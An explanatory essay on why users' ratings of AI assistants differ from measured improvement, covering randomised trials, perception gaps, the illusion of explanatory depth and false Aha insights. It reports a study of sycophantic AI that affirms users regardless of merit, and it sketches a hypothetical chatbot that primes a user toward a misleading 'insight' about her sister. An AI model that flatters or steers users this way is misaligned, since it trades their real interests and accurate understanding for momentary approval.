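# Feeling helped and being helped: how to tell felt insight from real improvement when evaluating AI assistance

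## Feeling helped and being helped as two different measurements

Companies and researchers often judge AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by asking users whether the assistant helped, through a star rating, a thumbs-up button or a question about time saved. Whether the user ended up better off has to be measured separately. Medicine, psychology and economics faced the same problem long before chatbots, because patients and trainees can credit a remedy or a course that didn't help them. People who evaluate AI assistance now borrow methods from those fields.

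Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister over the care of a parent and describes the quarrel to a chatbot one evening. The chatbot takes her side, states her reasons more clearly than she had, and drafts a message for her to send. She feels better and gives the conversation five stars. Feeling better that night is part of being helped. But we can't tell from her rating whether she would have calmed down anyway, by bedtime or after calling a friend, or whether the message will mend the quarrel or prolong it.

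*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment close to her situation, which followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI, meaning one that agrees with and affirms its user regardless of merit. Others used a neutral AI, an AI that challenged them, or no AI. Users of the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and felt better after them. But they also reported less satisfaction with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and they spent no less time with others, but a company that collected only ratings of the AI conversations would have missed the lower satisfaction.

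### The half of the comparison that nobody sees

*Felt benefit* is the user's own report that the assistance helped, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or an estimate of time saved. *Measured gain* is the difference between a user's outcome with the assistance and what that outcome would have been without it:

gain = Y(with AI) − Y(without AI)

Y is whatever outcome matters, such as a test score, the quality of a report or a person's mood a month later. The notation follows *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986), which builds on the work of the statistician Donald Rubin. Holland's example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can then see the child's score after the new programme or after the standard one, but not both. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it also applies to chatbot users. The woman with the quarrel cannot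 remember how her evening would have gone without the chatbot, because that evening did not happen.

It rarely feels that way to users, and another of Holland's examples helps explain why. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on feels sure that the switch did it, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That assumption is reasonable, since rooms do not normally light up by themselves. Users who compare how they felt before and after a chat similarly assume that their mood would otherwise have stayed the same, but moods change on their own.

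What "without AI" means also depends on what the person would have done instead. Holland stresses that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative, and the alternative to an AI assistant might be a search engine, a friend, a textbook or nothing. The same chat can be much more helpful than nothing but less helpful than the friend.

*Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, by the economists Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), distinguishes satisfaction questions, which ask for a judgement of quality, from questions that ask people to compare their outcome with what would have happened otherwise. A star rating measures satisfaction, while "How much time did this save you?" asks for a comparison, and its answer is in a unit that a trial can also measure. When the units match, we can calculate the *perception gap*, which is felt benefit minus measured gain.

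People can overestimate or underestimate how much AI has helped them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review, compares two trials of programmers. In a trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced developers thought AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had lengthened it by 19%, a gap of 39 percentage points. In a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, programmers finished a standard task 56% faster but put their productivity gain at about 35%, roughly 21 points too low, so no fixed discount would correct both groups' estimates.

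### How groups stand in for the missing outcome

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without a treatment, but we can estimate the average effect across people. Holland's solution is to subtract the average outcome of people who don't get the treatment, the *control group*, from the average outcome of people who do. This works only if the two groups are otherwise similar, and people who choose to use AI may well be keener, richer or more desperate than people who don't. *Random assignment* deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the assistant. The groups can still be uneven, but chance doesn't systematically favour either one, and the unevenness shrinks as the groups grow.

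*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared students' scores before and after tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. Students took a practice section, spent an hour with AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated educational videos, then took a second section with new questions and no help. Their scores could have risen even without tutoring, because every student also spent five minutes reviewing mistakes and a test can be easier the second time simply because it is familiar. The video group had the same advantages, so subtracting its gain removes their effect. After that subtraction, the gain from AI tutoring was 6.15 percentage points, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27.

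The trial had no group that practised GRE problems alone, as Northcutt and colleagues point out. The 6.15 points are therefore a gain over watching unrelated videos, and the gain over an hour with a workbook could be much smaller.

Points on one test do not compare easily with points on another, so researchers often divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The result is an *effect size* in standard deviations. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, with or without access to AI. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher, which is 0.28 standard deviations. If scores follow the usual bell curve,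 a gain of that size moves a student from the middle of the control group to about its 61st percentile. It is also roughly a third of one question on a five-question test. About 70% of the students with access used AI, so the figure is the average effect of having access, across both those who used it and those who did not.

Any such number comes from one sample of people, and another sample would give a somewhat different result. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers ran the same trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. The interval in the GRE trial runs from 4.08 to 8.21 points, well above zero. The interval in the Copilot trial runs from 21% to 89%, which is strong evidence that the tool sped people up, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

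In *preregistration*, researchers record in advance which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them. Without that record, a team could measure eight outcomes, find that two came out well and report only those two, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists among its threats to sound conclusions. The guidelines also propose a test for any claimed benefit: it should fit into one sentence that names the people, the form of AI access, the size of the change with its interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. The GRE result passes this test. Among students recruited through the careers platform Handshake, an hour of AI tutoring raised GRE practice scores by 6.15 points (4.08 to 8.21) compared with an hour of unrelated videos, measured immediately afterwards. The claim "Nine in ten users say it helped them learn" fails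 because it contains no comparison.

### Inflated size and poor discrimination

Suppose a school tries two AI tutors and measures their effect with a 100-point test that has a standard deviation of 20 points. Students rate tutor A at 4.6 out of 5 and tutor B at 4.1. Compared with a control group, A raises scores by 0.4 points (0.02 standard deviations) and B raises them by 3 points (0.15 standard deviations). If the school chose by ratings, it would buy A, even though B improves scores more.

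Suppose the school asks students to estimate their gain in points instead of stars. If both groups overstate their gain by five points, users of A claim 5.4 points and users of B claim 8. Both figures are far too high, but the school still chooses B, the better tool. If users of A instead guess 3 points and users of B guess 0.4, the school chooses A, the worse one, even though the average guess, with equal numbers in each group, matches the average gain of 1.7 points. The accuracy of the average estimate therefore doesn't show whether users rank the tools correctly.

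*Inflated size* means that users overstate the benefit on average. *Poor discrimination* means that an evaluator can't tell from their reports which users gained, or which assistant is better. Inflation is easier to correct, because an evaluator who has measured it once in a similar setting can subtract it. If reports are unrelated to gains, no adjustment can make them informative.

People can rate an AI tool as less helpful even when it improves their work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 297 workers who wrote professional briefs with AI. One group had extra panels that made them state their goal and break the task into parts before the AI drafted anything. Their briefs were better by 0.29 standard deviations, but they rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on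 a five-point scale. The study was not preregistered, so its findings deserve some caution. The panels also lengthened the task from about 16 minutes to 28, and a busy worker might fairly give a lower rating for that. But a rating that includes the extra time does not measure whether the brief improved.

Most evidence on whether people know who among them benefited comes from outside AI. Smith and colleagues took three randomised trials of American employment and welfare programmes, estimated how the effect varied between kinds of participant, and checked whether those with larger estimated effects also gave the programme more credit. They found essentially no relationship in two of the trials and a modest one in the third, which they tentatively attributed to a better-worded question. Participants' answers still followed a pattern. In a related paper on one of the programmes, *Are Program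 Participants Good Evaluators?*, the same economists found that people gave more credit when they had received more intensive services, were doing well afterwards, or were doing better than before. These are sensible clues, but none of them shows how the person would have done without the programme.

People's estimates of how much they were helped can be too high and also fail to show who was helped most. McKenzie (2016), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, asked entrants in a business plan competition how their firms would have fared had the result gone the other way. Winners, who received an average of about $50,000, overestimated how much the money had helped their firms grow. Entrants' answers also did not show which groups had gained most.

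People do better when they get feedback on how they did. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students talked with assistants whose past helpfulness differed. When the students got no feedback after each conversation, the assistants' final influence was about the same whatever their record, moving students' confidence by 46, 43 and 45 percentage points in the three conditions. With feedback, assistants with better records had more influence. Most chatbot users are like the students without feedback, because nobody tells them later whether the advice was good.

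Some people judge their gains well. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who were allowed to use AI estimated its effect on their scores almost correctly, while students without access overestimated how much it would have helped them. In a trial of enterprise support for unemployed young people in Africa, Jakiela and co-authors found "remarkably accurate beliefs" about how the programmes affected participants' choice of occupation. Both results are evidence against a general rule that users exaggerate. They provide less evidence about discrimination, because a group can be right about its average gain while its members have little idea which of them gained.

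### Understanding, decisions and wellbeing

How well a felt benefit can be checked depends on the kind of help. *Understanding* is the easiest to check. A student who says that an assistant made a topic clear can take a test without the assistant, and the test has an answer key that doesn't depend on the student's opinion. Comparing the results with those of a control group that studied without the assistant can show whether the assistant made the difference.

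*Decisions*, which here include the work people produce, can be partly checked. Some tasks have a right answer or a finishing time. Others need a judge, and judges disagree. In the study of briefs, automated scores and human ratings of the same essays correlated at 0.66, which is respectable but far from perfect. The result of choosing a job or medical treatment may take years to appear, and luck can make a good decision turn out badly or a bad one turn out well. An evaluator may have to ask whether the person weighed the right considerations and leave open whether things turned out well.

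The check is limited for *wellbeing*, because the outcome is largely self-reported. If the woman with the quarrel says she feels calm, no instrument can show that she is wrong. But she has no special authority on whether the chatbot made her calm. Researchers can test that by asking people in both groups how they are, without mentioning the AI, and comparing the answers. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends following people beyond the session to separate momentary relief from more lasting benefit, and the UK AI Security Institute did this in a trial of AI advice on personal problems.

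### What a good rating is good evidence of

Felt benefit still has value. Comfort on a bad evening is worth having even if it changes nothing by the end of the week. Enjoyment matters too, and the students whom Contractor and Reyes allowed to use AI rated their enjoyment 11% higher. People also go back to what feels useful, and students have to use a tutor to learn from it.

A user's rating is decent evidence of what a conversation was like, because the user was there for it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants and pick one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Both groups gave believable accounts of their conversations, but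 they could not observe whether their lives would go better as a result.

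## Why people think they understand more than they do

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how a heat pump warms a house, reads the answer and says they now understand it. They are sincere, but they probably overestimate their understanding, because they haven't yet tried to explain a heat pump to anyone. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, the tendency to believe one can explain how something works in more detail than one can. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), and most later studies use some version of their procedure.

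### Rating, explaining and rating again

In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson describes how participants first learned to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale. The training used a crossbow as its example and showed what explanations worth 1, 4 and 7 would look like. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they next wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the item works, with each step causing the next, and rated their understanding again.

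Most people can write that pulling the slider on a zip makes the teeth lock together. Fewer can add that the slider's Y-shaped channel brings the two rows of teeth together at an angle, so that the bump on each tooth fits into the hollow of the one opposite. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) reports that people asked about cylinder locks, flush toilets and bicycles may name only one or two correct components.

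After the explanation, participants tried to answer a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer. For a lock, it might be how a burglar would pick it. Participants then read an expert's account, which they could compare with their own, and rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) cites a calculation of the drop from two of the original studies: 0.49 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating after explaining would have been at about the 31st percentile of the ratings before.

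Rozenblit and Keil also repeated the experiment with facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and film plots. People's ratings of how well they knew these fell little or not at all, so Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion is more than ordinary overconfidence. People can check whether they know the capital of Peru by trying to recall it, so their first rating already reflects a test of their knowledge.

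Later evidence on that contrast is mixed. Meyers (2024), in the thesis *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, found no illusion for common procedures but found one for the plots of familiar films. When common procedures were added to a list of other topics, the illusion disappeared. This suggests that the size of the fall in people's ratings of their understanding depends on which items are tested together, as well as on what people know.

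### Where the extra confidence comes from

Researchers have not settled on a cause, and several may operate at once. One proposal is that people mistake the parts they can see or name for the mechanism. A cyclist can picture the pedals, chain and back wheel, and the picture feels complete until someone asks how the gears change. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) describes complex systems as having levels, like a machine made of smaller machines. People who can name the parts at the top level often assume they also understand the levels beneath.

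A related mistake is to confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. The question "How does this work?" can mean either. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, who asks this to find out which button to press, not how short-range radio works. If participants take the first rating question to be about how to use the thing, some of the later fall in their ratings comes from interpreting the question differently.

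Abstract thinking may also hide gaps in understanding. A person who thinks of a bicycle as a cheap way to get to work has no reason to notice what they don't know about its gears. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, tested this indirectly by studying power, which according to one theory makes people think more abstractly. They manipulated or measured how powerful participants felt in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Power made people more confident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion. This is weak support for the abstraction account, but some evidence that the illusion differs from general confidence.

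People also get little practice explaining mechanisms aloud, though most of us recall facts and follow procedures every day. It is also harder to tell when an explanation is complete than when a fact has been recalled. Naming a capital has a clear end, but an explanation of how a refrigerator works can always go one level deeper. Reading explanations is no substitute for giving them. Keil cites experiments in which students thought they had understood a passage deeply but had overlooked outright contradictions in it.

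Educated people can still overestimate their understanding, even in their own field. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their degree subjects but not everyday topics. In earlier work, they had found that people overestimated their understanding more when they felt they ought to know about a topic. But in their 2024 experiment, in which 255 students rated their understanding of events in their country's history, the social desirability of the knowledge had no direct effect.

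The cause most relevant to AI is that people mistake access to knowledge for knowledge of their own. Everyone depends on other people's expertise, and Keil regards this as a strength. A cell biologist who knows whom to trust can use results from X-ray crystallography without being able to produce them. But people overestimate their understanding when they lose track of who holds the knowledge. In a 2016 study that Wilson describes, Sloman and Rabb told people about invented phenomena, so the participants could not have known anything about them. People rated their own understanding higher when they heard that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easy to access.

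Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, looked for the same confusion in internet search across nine experiments. Some participants looked up the answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others did not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. The searchers rated themselves higher, even in a version where the comparison group read the same explanations without searching for them. When asked to choose an image showing how active their brains would be while answering, the searchers also picked images with more activity. Fisher and colleagues took this as a sign that people believed the knowledge was in their heads, and were not just counting the internet as part of their ability.

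Eliseev and Marsh (2023) repeated the comparison between searching for explanations and only reading them, and again found that searchers were more confident. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends the idea to questions put to an AI and predicts that the illusion will grow as answers become easier to get. However, search engines and chatbots differ in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. Searchers have to choose among pages and can see that other people wrote them, whereas a chatbot gives one answer, tailored to the question.

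### A specific gap or general humility

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found in three preregistered experiments that trying to explain a zip also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things, such as snow. This is evidence against the usual account of why ratings fall, which is that people find they can't explain a zip and so learn something about their knowledge of zips in particular.

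Participants rated their understanding of six items, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. The first two experiments used only mechanical devices, and the third added natural phenomena and economic topics such as trade with China. In the second and third experiments, a control group typed a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item. The table gives the average drop between the two ratings, in points on a seven-point scale.

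| Experiment | Item the person explained | Items the person did not explain | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | none |
| 2 (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Ratings of the unexplained items fell at least as far as ratings of the explained one. Ratings also fell in the control group, so part of the usual effect comes from being asked the same question twice. People may reconsider, or they may take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. After subtracting the control group's fall, ratings of the explained item fell by 0.17 points in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third, while ratings of the unexplained items fell by 0.25 and 0.27.

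These remainders are small, and more people seem to have dropped out of the explaining groups than out of the control groups, which makes the groups less comparable. Meyers and colleagues also warn against concluding that explaining something else works better, because the pattern varied across items. In the third experiment, people who explained a speedometer rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher afterwards but their understanding of everything else lower.

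They offer two readings. The first is that people hold many separate illusions, and failing at one explanation makes them doubt the others. The second is that the illusion is general overconfidence, which any failed explanation reduces. Neither reading fits well with an unpublished study they discuss, in which Roeder and Nelson found that explaining how to boil an egg could also lower people's ratings of how well they understood other topics, even though most people can explain how to boil an egg.

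Wilson objects that Meyers and colleagues put all the second ratings on one page, which invites people to compare the item they explained with the others. In Wilson's first experiment, participants explained six of twelve devices, and ratings of the unexplained devices again fell further. In a second experiment, the effect partly lasted for a week, even for devices people had not seen before. However, the first experiment had no group that explained nothing, so it can't separate the effect of explaining from that of being asked twice.

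Wilson also raises *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people measured at an extreme to score closer to average next time. Some people who first rated themselves a 7 will rate themselves lower the second time just because their first rating was a poor guess, and some who began at 1 will rate themselves higher for the same reason, so regression alone should not lower a whole group's average. It becomes a serious problem if researchers look only at people who began with high ratings.

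The best evidence that people notice specific gaps in their understanding comes from Meyers's 2024 thesis, which covers six experiments and used ChatGPT to score the quality of people's written explanations. The further an explanation fell short of what the person had claimed to know, the more they lowered their rating of their own knowledge of that item. Ratings of items they hadn't explained showed no such relationship. Meyers concludes that explaining makes people notice particular gaps in their understanding of what they explained and, for a while, feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

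Of the two effects, only the specific one can help someone evaluating an AI assistant tell users who learned something from those who did not. If explaining made everyone more modest by the same amount, users' reports would be less inflated but no better at distinguishing between them. For example, if every user's rating dropped by half a point, the ranking of users and of assistants would stay the same.

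### When the explanation comes from an AI

Before chatbots were common, banks and other organisations were using *machine-learning models*, programs that learn to make predictions from past cases, and wanted to show staff why a model had made a given prediction. Chromik and colleagues examined whether such explanations give people a false sense of understanding the model.

The participants played private lenders on a fictional lending website. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default, and coloured shading showed how much each fact about the borrower contributed to the prediction. The shading came from SHAP, a widely used method that takes the difference between a borrower's predicted risk and the average risk and divides it among the facts. Suppose the average risk is 30% and this borrower's is 45%. SHAP might assign 12 of the extra 15 points to a bad credit record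 and 5 to the lack of a degree, and subtract 2 because the borrower is married.

A breakdown of one prediction doesn't give the rule behind all of them. The facts can interact, so a missing degree can matter a lot for one borrower and hardly at all for another. A lender who has read several breakdowns may feel able to predict the next one and be wrong. Chromik and colleagues studied 40 people under observation and another 107 online, and found that people's sense of understanding fell once they had to show it. This is early evidence that rating scales can mislead in AI research, where the whole evaluation was, and often still is, a single question about how well users understood.

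*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint, reports an experiment that applied the explanatory-depth procedure to what a chatbot tells people about the world. In the study, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. One group first put the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had checked in advance. A second group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing.

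The students who used the chatbot had the largest gap between their prediction and their later rating of what they had written. Their explanations were also less accurate than those of the students who were given the texts. Since both groups had the same information, the difference must come from how they got it. Perhaps the chatbot users read less carefully, or felt that asking a good question was part of knowing the answer, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

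The design is good because it changes the source while keeping the content the same, whereas most comparisons between AI and other sources change both. The sample is small, though, with about 34 students per group if the groups were equal, and there were only four questions. The larger gap arose partly because these students wrote worse explanations and so deserved a harsher rating afterwards. By the end, their opinion of themselves may have been fairly accurate. They overestimated themselves when they made their predictions, which is the point at which a real user would close the chat and press thumbs-up. The comparison with readers of the same text also doesn't show that the chatbot did harm, because students who used it may still have explained more than they could have with no material at all.

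People can also misjudge their own skills after working with AI. In *The LLM Fallacy*, Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) propose that users take AI-assisted work as evidence of what they could do alone. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Someone who has used AI to produce a working program may come to think of themselves as a programmer, and someone who has used it to write fluent emails in Portuguese may overrate their Portuguese. People can make this mistake even when the AI's work has no errors.

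People who use AI may overestimate their own understanding for several reasons. The work emerges from a long exchange of requests and drafts, so it is hard to tell afterwards who contributed what. The text reads smoothly, which people tend to take as a sign of skill. Users also do less of the work themselves, so they have fewer chances to discover what they can't do, and they never see how the AI arrived at its answer.

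This is plausible, and it resembles what Fisher, Goddu and Keil found with search. But Kim and colleagues present a concept and recurring patterns from coding, hiring and other settings, which they say are not controlled validation. A direct test would ask people who had worked with AI to predict how they would do without it, and then have them work without it. The nearest result so far is mixed evidence for the proposal. In Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment, students allowed to use AI judged its effect on their unaided scores almost correctly. But they had only just met the topic, and someone who has relied on an assistant for a year might judge less well.

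### Asking for the explanation before the rating

An evaluator can easily borrow the central step of Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. After users chat with an AI about heat pumps, the evaluator closes the chat, asks them to write out how a heat pump works, and only then asks them to rate their understanding. The instructions should make clear that the question is about the mechanism. Meyers and colleagues asked people to state "precisely how each step causes the next step", which makes it hard to answer with operating instructions.

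A comparison group should do the same writing and rating after learning from another source, or from none. Without it, the evaluator can't tell whether a modest rating reflects the assistant or the act of explaining, which can itself lower people's ratings of their own understanding. If users rate themselves before and after writing, some of them should do an unrelated task in between, as the control group did with its bedroom, so that the evaluator can subtract the effect of being asked twice. It also helps to have people rate a topic they never discussed with the AI. If that rating falls just as far, the fall is weak evidence about what the chat taught them.

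The rating people give after writing an explanation is more considered, but it is still a self-report. People lower their ratings for the gaps they notice, and someone who confidently writes out a wrong mechanism hasn't noticed any. Some people rated their understanding of speedometers higher after explaining one, but their ratings don't show whether they explained it well. Someone who knows how a speedometer works could find out by marking the written explanations.

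## When the feeling of insight signals truth and when it does not

In a common laboratory puzzle, people see three words, such as crab, pine and sauce, and look for a fourth that forms a compound with each. Some people test candidates one at a time. Others make no progress until "apple" suddenly comes to mind, and they feel sure of it before checking it. Psychologists call this an *Aha experience*, the sudden feeling that a solution or idea makes sense and is right.

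People can have the same feeling that something "suddenly clicked" when a chatbot explains a software bug or a relative's behaviour. This is a strong form of felt benefit, and an evaluator who hears it reported needs to know how often ideas that click are right. Psychologists know this fairly well for puzzles, where the rate varies a great deal with the kind of puzzle and with what people were reading just before.

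### How researchers record an Aha

Researchers usually study insight by describing the Aha feeling to people and then giving them a series of short puzzles. After each answer, people report whether they had an Aha, and sometimes rate its strength on a ten-point scale. Because the puzzles have an answer key, researchers can compare these reports with whether each answer was correct. Early studies looked only at correct solutions, so they could not show how often an Aha came with a wrong one.

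When people report an Aha after answering, the report may partly reflect second thoughts about the answer. In *Getting a grip on insight*, Laukkonen, Ingledew and colleagues (2021) therefore had people squeeze a dynamometer, which measures grip strength, as soon as they felt an Aha. Solutions that came with an Aha were more likely to be correct. People also unintentionally squeezed harder when the feeling was stronger, and a harder squeeze was a further sign that the solution was correct. So the feeling seems to give some indication of whether an answer is right before people have reflected on it.

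### The case for trusting it

Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, ran four experiments with word puzzles, picture puzzles and mixtures of the two. People had about 15 seconds for each puzzle and then said whether they had solved it by insight or by deliberate steps (analysis). According to Otto's summary for Drexel University, *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, 94% of insight answers to the word puzzles were correct, against 78% of analytic ones. On the picture puzzles the figures were 78% and 42%. Other laboratories have found the same pattern with magic tricks and anagrams, and Danek and Salvi (2020) titled their paper *Moment of truth: why Aha! Experiences are correct*.

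Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight enters awareness only when the unconscious work behind it is complete, whereas people can break off a conscious analysis early and guess. The timing of the errors fits this. In the last five seconds before the deadline, 34% of answers to the word puzzles were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier answers, and most of the late errors came from people who reported analysis. Part of the advantage of insight therefore comes from the deadline, which pushes people who are still analyzing to guess. Without a deadline, someone who works through a problem might do as well as someone who waits for an insight.

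Insight answers can also be correct more often than analytic ones and still be mostly wrong. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports results from more than 400 people on three kinds of word puzzle. On the first two kinds, 63% of insight answers were correct, compared with 38% and 34% of analytic ones. On the last and hardest kind, 38% of insight answers were correct, compared with 19% of analytic ones.

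*Insight and the selection of ideas* (Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues, 2023) sets out in full the main theory of why the feeling tracks accuracy, the *Eureka heuristic*. According to this theory, people unconsciously combine the knowledge they have built up, much of which they can't put into words. When a new idea emerges, the strength of the Aha reflects how well the idea fits what they already know. People then use the feeling as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, treating a strong Aha as a sign of a good idea and acting on it without reviewing the evidence, much as they eat when hungry without working out what nutrients they need.

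The theory explains why experts' insights deserve more trust. In 2012 the mathematician Yitang Zhang was waiting to go to a concert when he saw how to prove a famous result about the gaps between prime numbers. He knew at once that the idea would work, though checking it took months. The idea fit what he had learned over decades of mathematics. A novice's idea can fit the novice's knowledge equally well and still be wrong, because that knowledge is thin or mistaken. *The Eureka Heuristic*, an earlier paper by Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen, uses the term *insight fallacy* for concluding that an idea is true solely because it came with an Aha.

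Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people rarely write about insights that failed. The mathematician John Nash, who had schizophrenia, had believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. He explained that he believed this because his ideas about supernatural beings "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did".

### Feelings that attach to the wrong claim

If people use the feeling of insight as evidence, an Aha about one thing should be able to mislead their judgment of another. *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 300 people. Participants saw statements with one word scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". They solved the anagram and then rated how likely the statement was to be true. Working out that the word is "lithium" provides no evidence about the weight of metals. Yet people gave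 higher truth ratings to statements whose anagram they had solved, even when the statements were false. The effect was largest, at 0.63 standard deviations, when solving the anagram had also produced an Aha.

Psychologists call this *insight misattribution*, in which people treat a feeling caused by one thing as evidence about another. Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, suggests that advertisers may already exploit it with posters that contain a small riddle. A passenger who solves the riddle enjoys the feeling of insight and may feel more convinced by the product as a result.

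A follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), used beliefs that nobody can easily prove. It recruited 3,000 Americans in two samples of 1,500, the second to check the first. Participants saw claims such as "Free will is a powerful ____" with the scrambled letters "oinliusl", had 15 seconds to find "illusion", and then rated the completed claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). In the first sample, claims averaged 7.21 when people reported an Aha and 6.35 when they did not. In the second, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. These differences are about a quarter of a standard deviation, much smaller than the effect in the 2020 study.

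The second experiment, with 1,564 people, tested whether the Aha and the claim have to occur together. One group solved anagrams inside the claims, as before. Another solved the anagram first, waited ten seconds, and then saw the claim. The average truth rating was 6.94 in the first group and 5.98 in the second, which was about the same as in two comparison groups that rated claims containing no anagram. With the delay, whether people had felt an Aha also made no reliable difference to their ratings.

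This is good evidence that the effect is short-lived, though weaker than the sample sizes suggest. Laukkonen and colleagues excluded people who solved no anagrams or all of them, and people who reported an Aha never or every time. These exclusions and dropouts left 676 of the 1,564 people in the analysis. Among correctly solved anagrams alone, the delay made no statistically significant difference to the effect of an Aha. People in the delay condition also did not see the unfinished claim while they solved the anagram. The feeling may therefore have faded within the ten seconds, or it may never have become attached to a claim they had not yet seen.

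### How to produce a false insight

In those experiments, the anagram solution was usually right, and the feeling of insight spread to something else. A *false insight* is an Aha experience attached to an idea that is itself wrong. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to produce them deliberately.

In one experiment, 150 students memorised ten related words, such as plants, grass, soil, compost and seedling, then tried to solve anagrams like RGNDENEA. The answer is ENDANGER, but after a list about gardens it looks like GARDENER, which has two Rs and one N where the anagram has one R and two Ns. Students had false insights on 37% of the anagrams designed to mislead them in this way, compared with 7% to 9% of the others. The false insights felt only slightly weaker than the correct ones (5.81 against 6.12 on a ten-point scale),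 so students could hardly have used the strength of the feeling to tell them apart.

A second experiment, with another 150 people, tested the effects of the word list and the letters separately. When people had read the related list and the letters resembled the tempting word, they had false insights on 24% of the lures. With the related list but randomly scrambled letters, the rate was 12%. In the two conditions with an unrelated list, the rates were 7% and 9%. The high rate therefore depended on both a context that brought the wrong answer to mind and letters that resembled it. The instruction to go with whatever solution jumped out may have raised all these rates.

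A conversation could supply the same two ingredients. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister spends half an hour talking with a chatbot about people who are controlling. If the chatbot then suggests that her sister arranged their mother's care to keep control, the idea of control is already in her mind, and the suggestion fits a few of the facts. It may feel like an insight whether or not it is true. Nobody has run this experiment with chatbots, so the comparison is a hypothesis.

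### What an Aha is worth as evidence

The two sets of results are compatible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how the same feeling can be trustworthy in one setting and close to worthless in another. Let b be the share of a person's ideas that are right, h the share of right ideas that come with an Aha, and f the share of wrong ideas that do. Then

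P(right given Aha) = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose h is 0.6 and f is 0.2, and someone has 100 ideas, of which 70 are right. Then 42 right ideas and 6 wrong ones come with an Aha, so 42 of the 48 Ahas, or 87.5%, are right. If the problems are harder and only 30 of the 100 ideas are right, but h and f stay the same, 18 right ideas and 14 wrong ones come with an Aha, and the share falls to about 56%.

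| Share of ideas that are right (b) | Right, given an Aha | Right, given no Aha | Right, given an Aha, if f rises to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

In the last column h equals f, so an Aha doesn't change the probability that an idea is right. The feeling then carries no information, however intense it is. An Aha multiplies the odds that an idea is right by the ratio of h to f. When h is 0.6 and f is 0.2, it triples those odds, but if fewer than a quarter of a person's ideas are right, most of their Ahas are still false.

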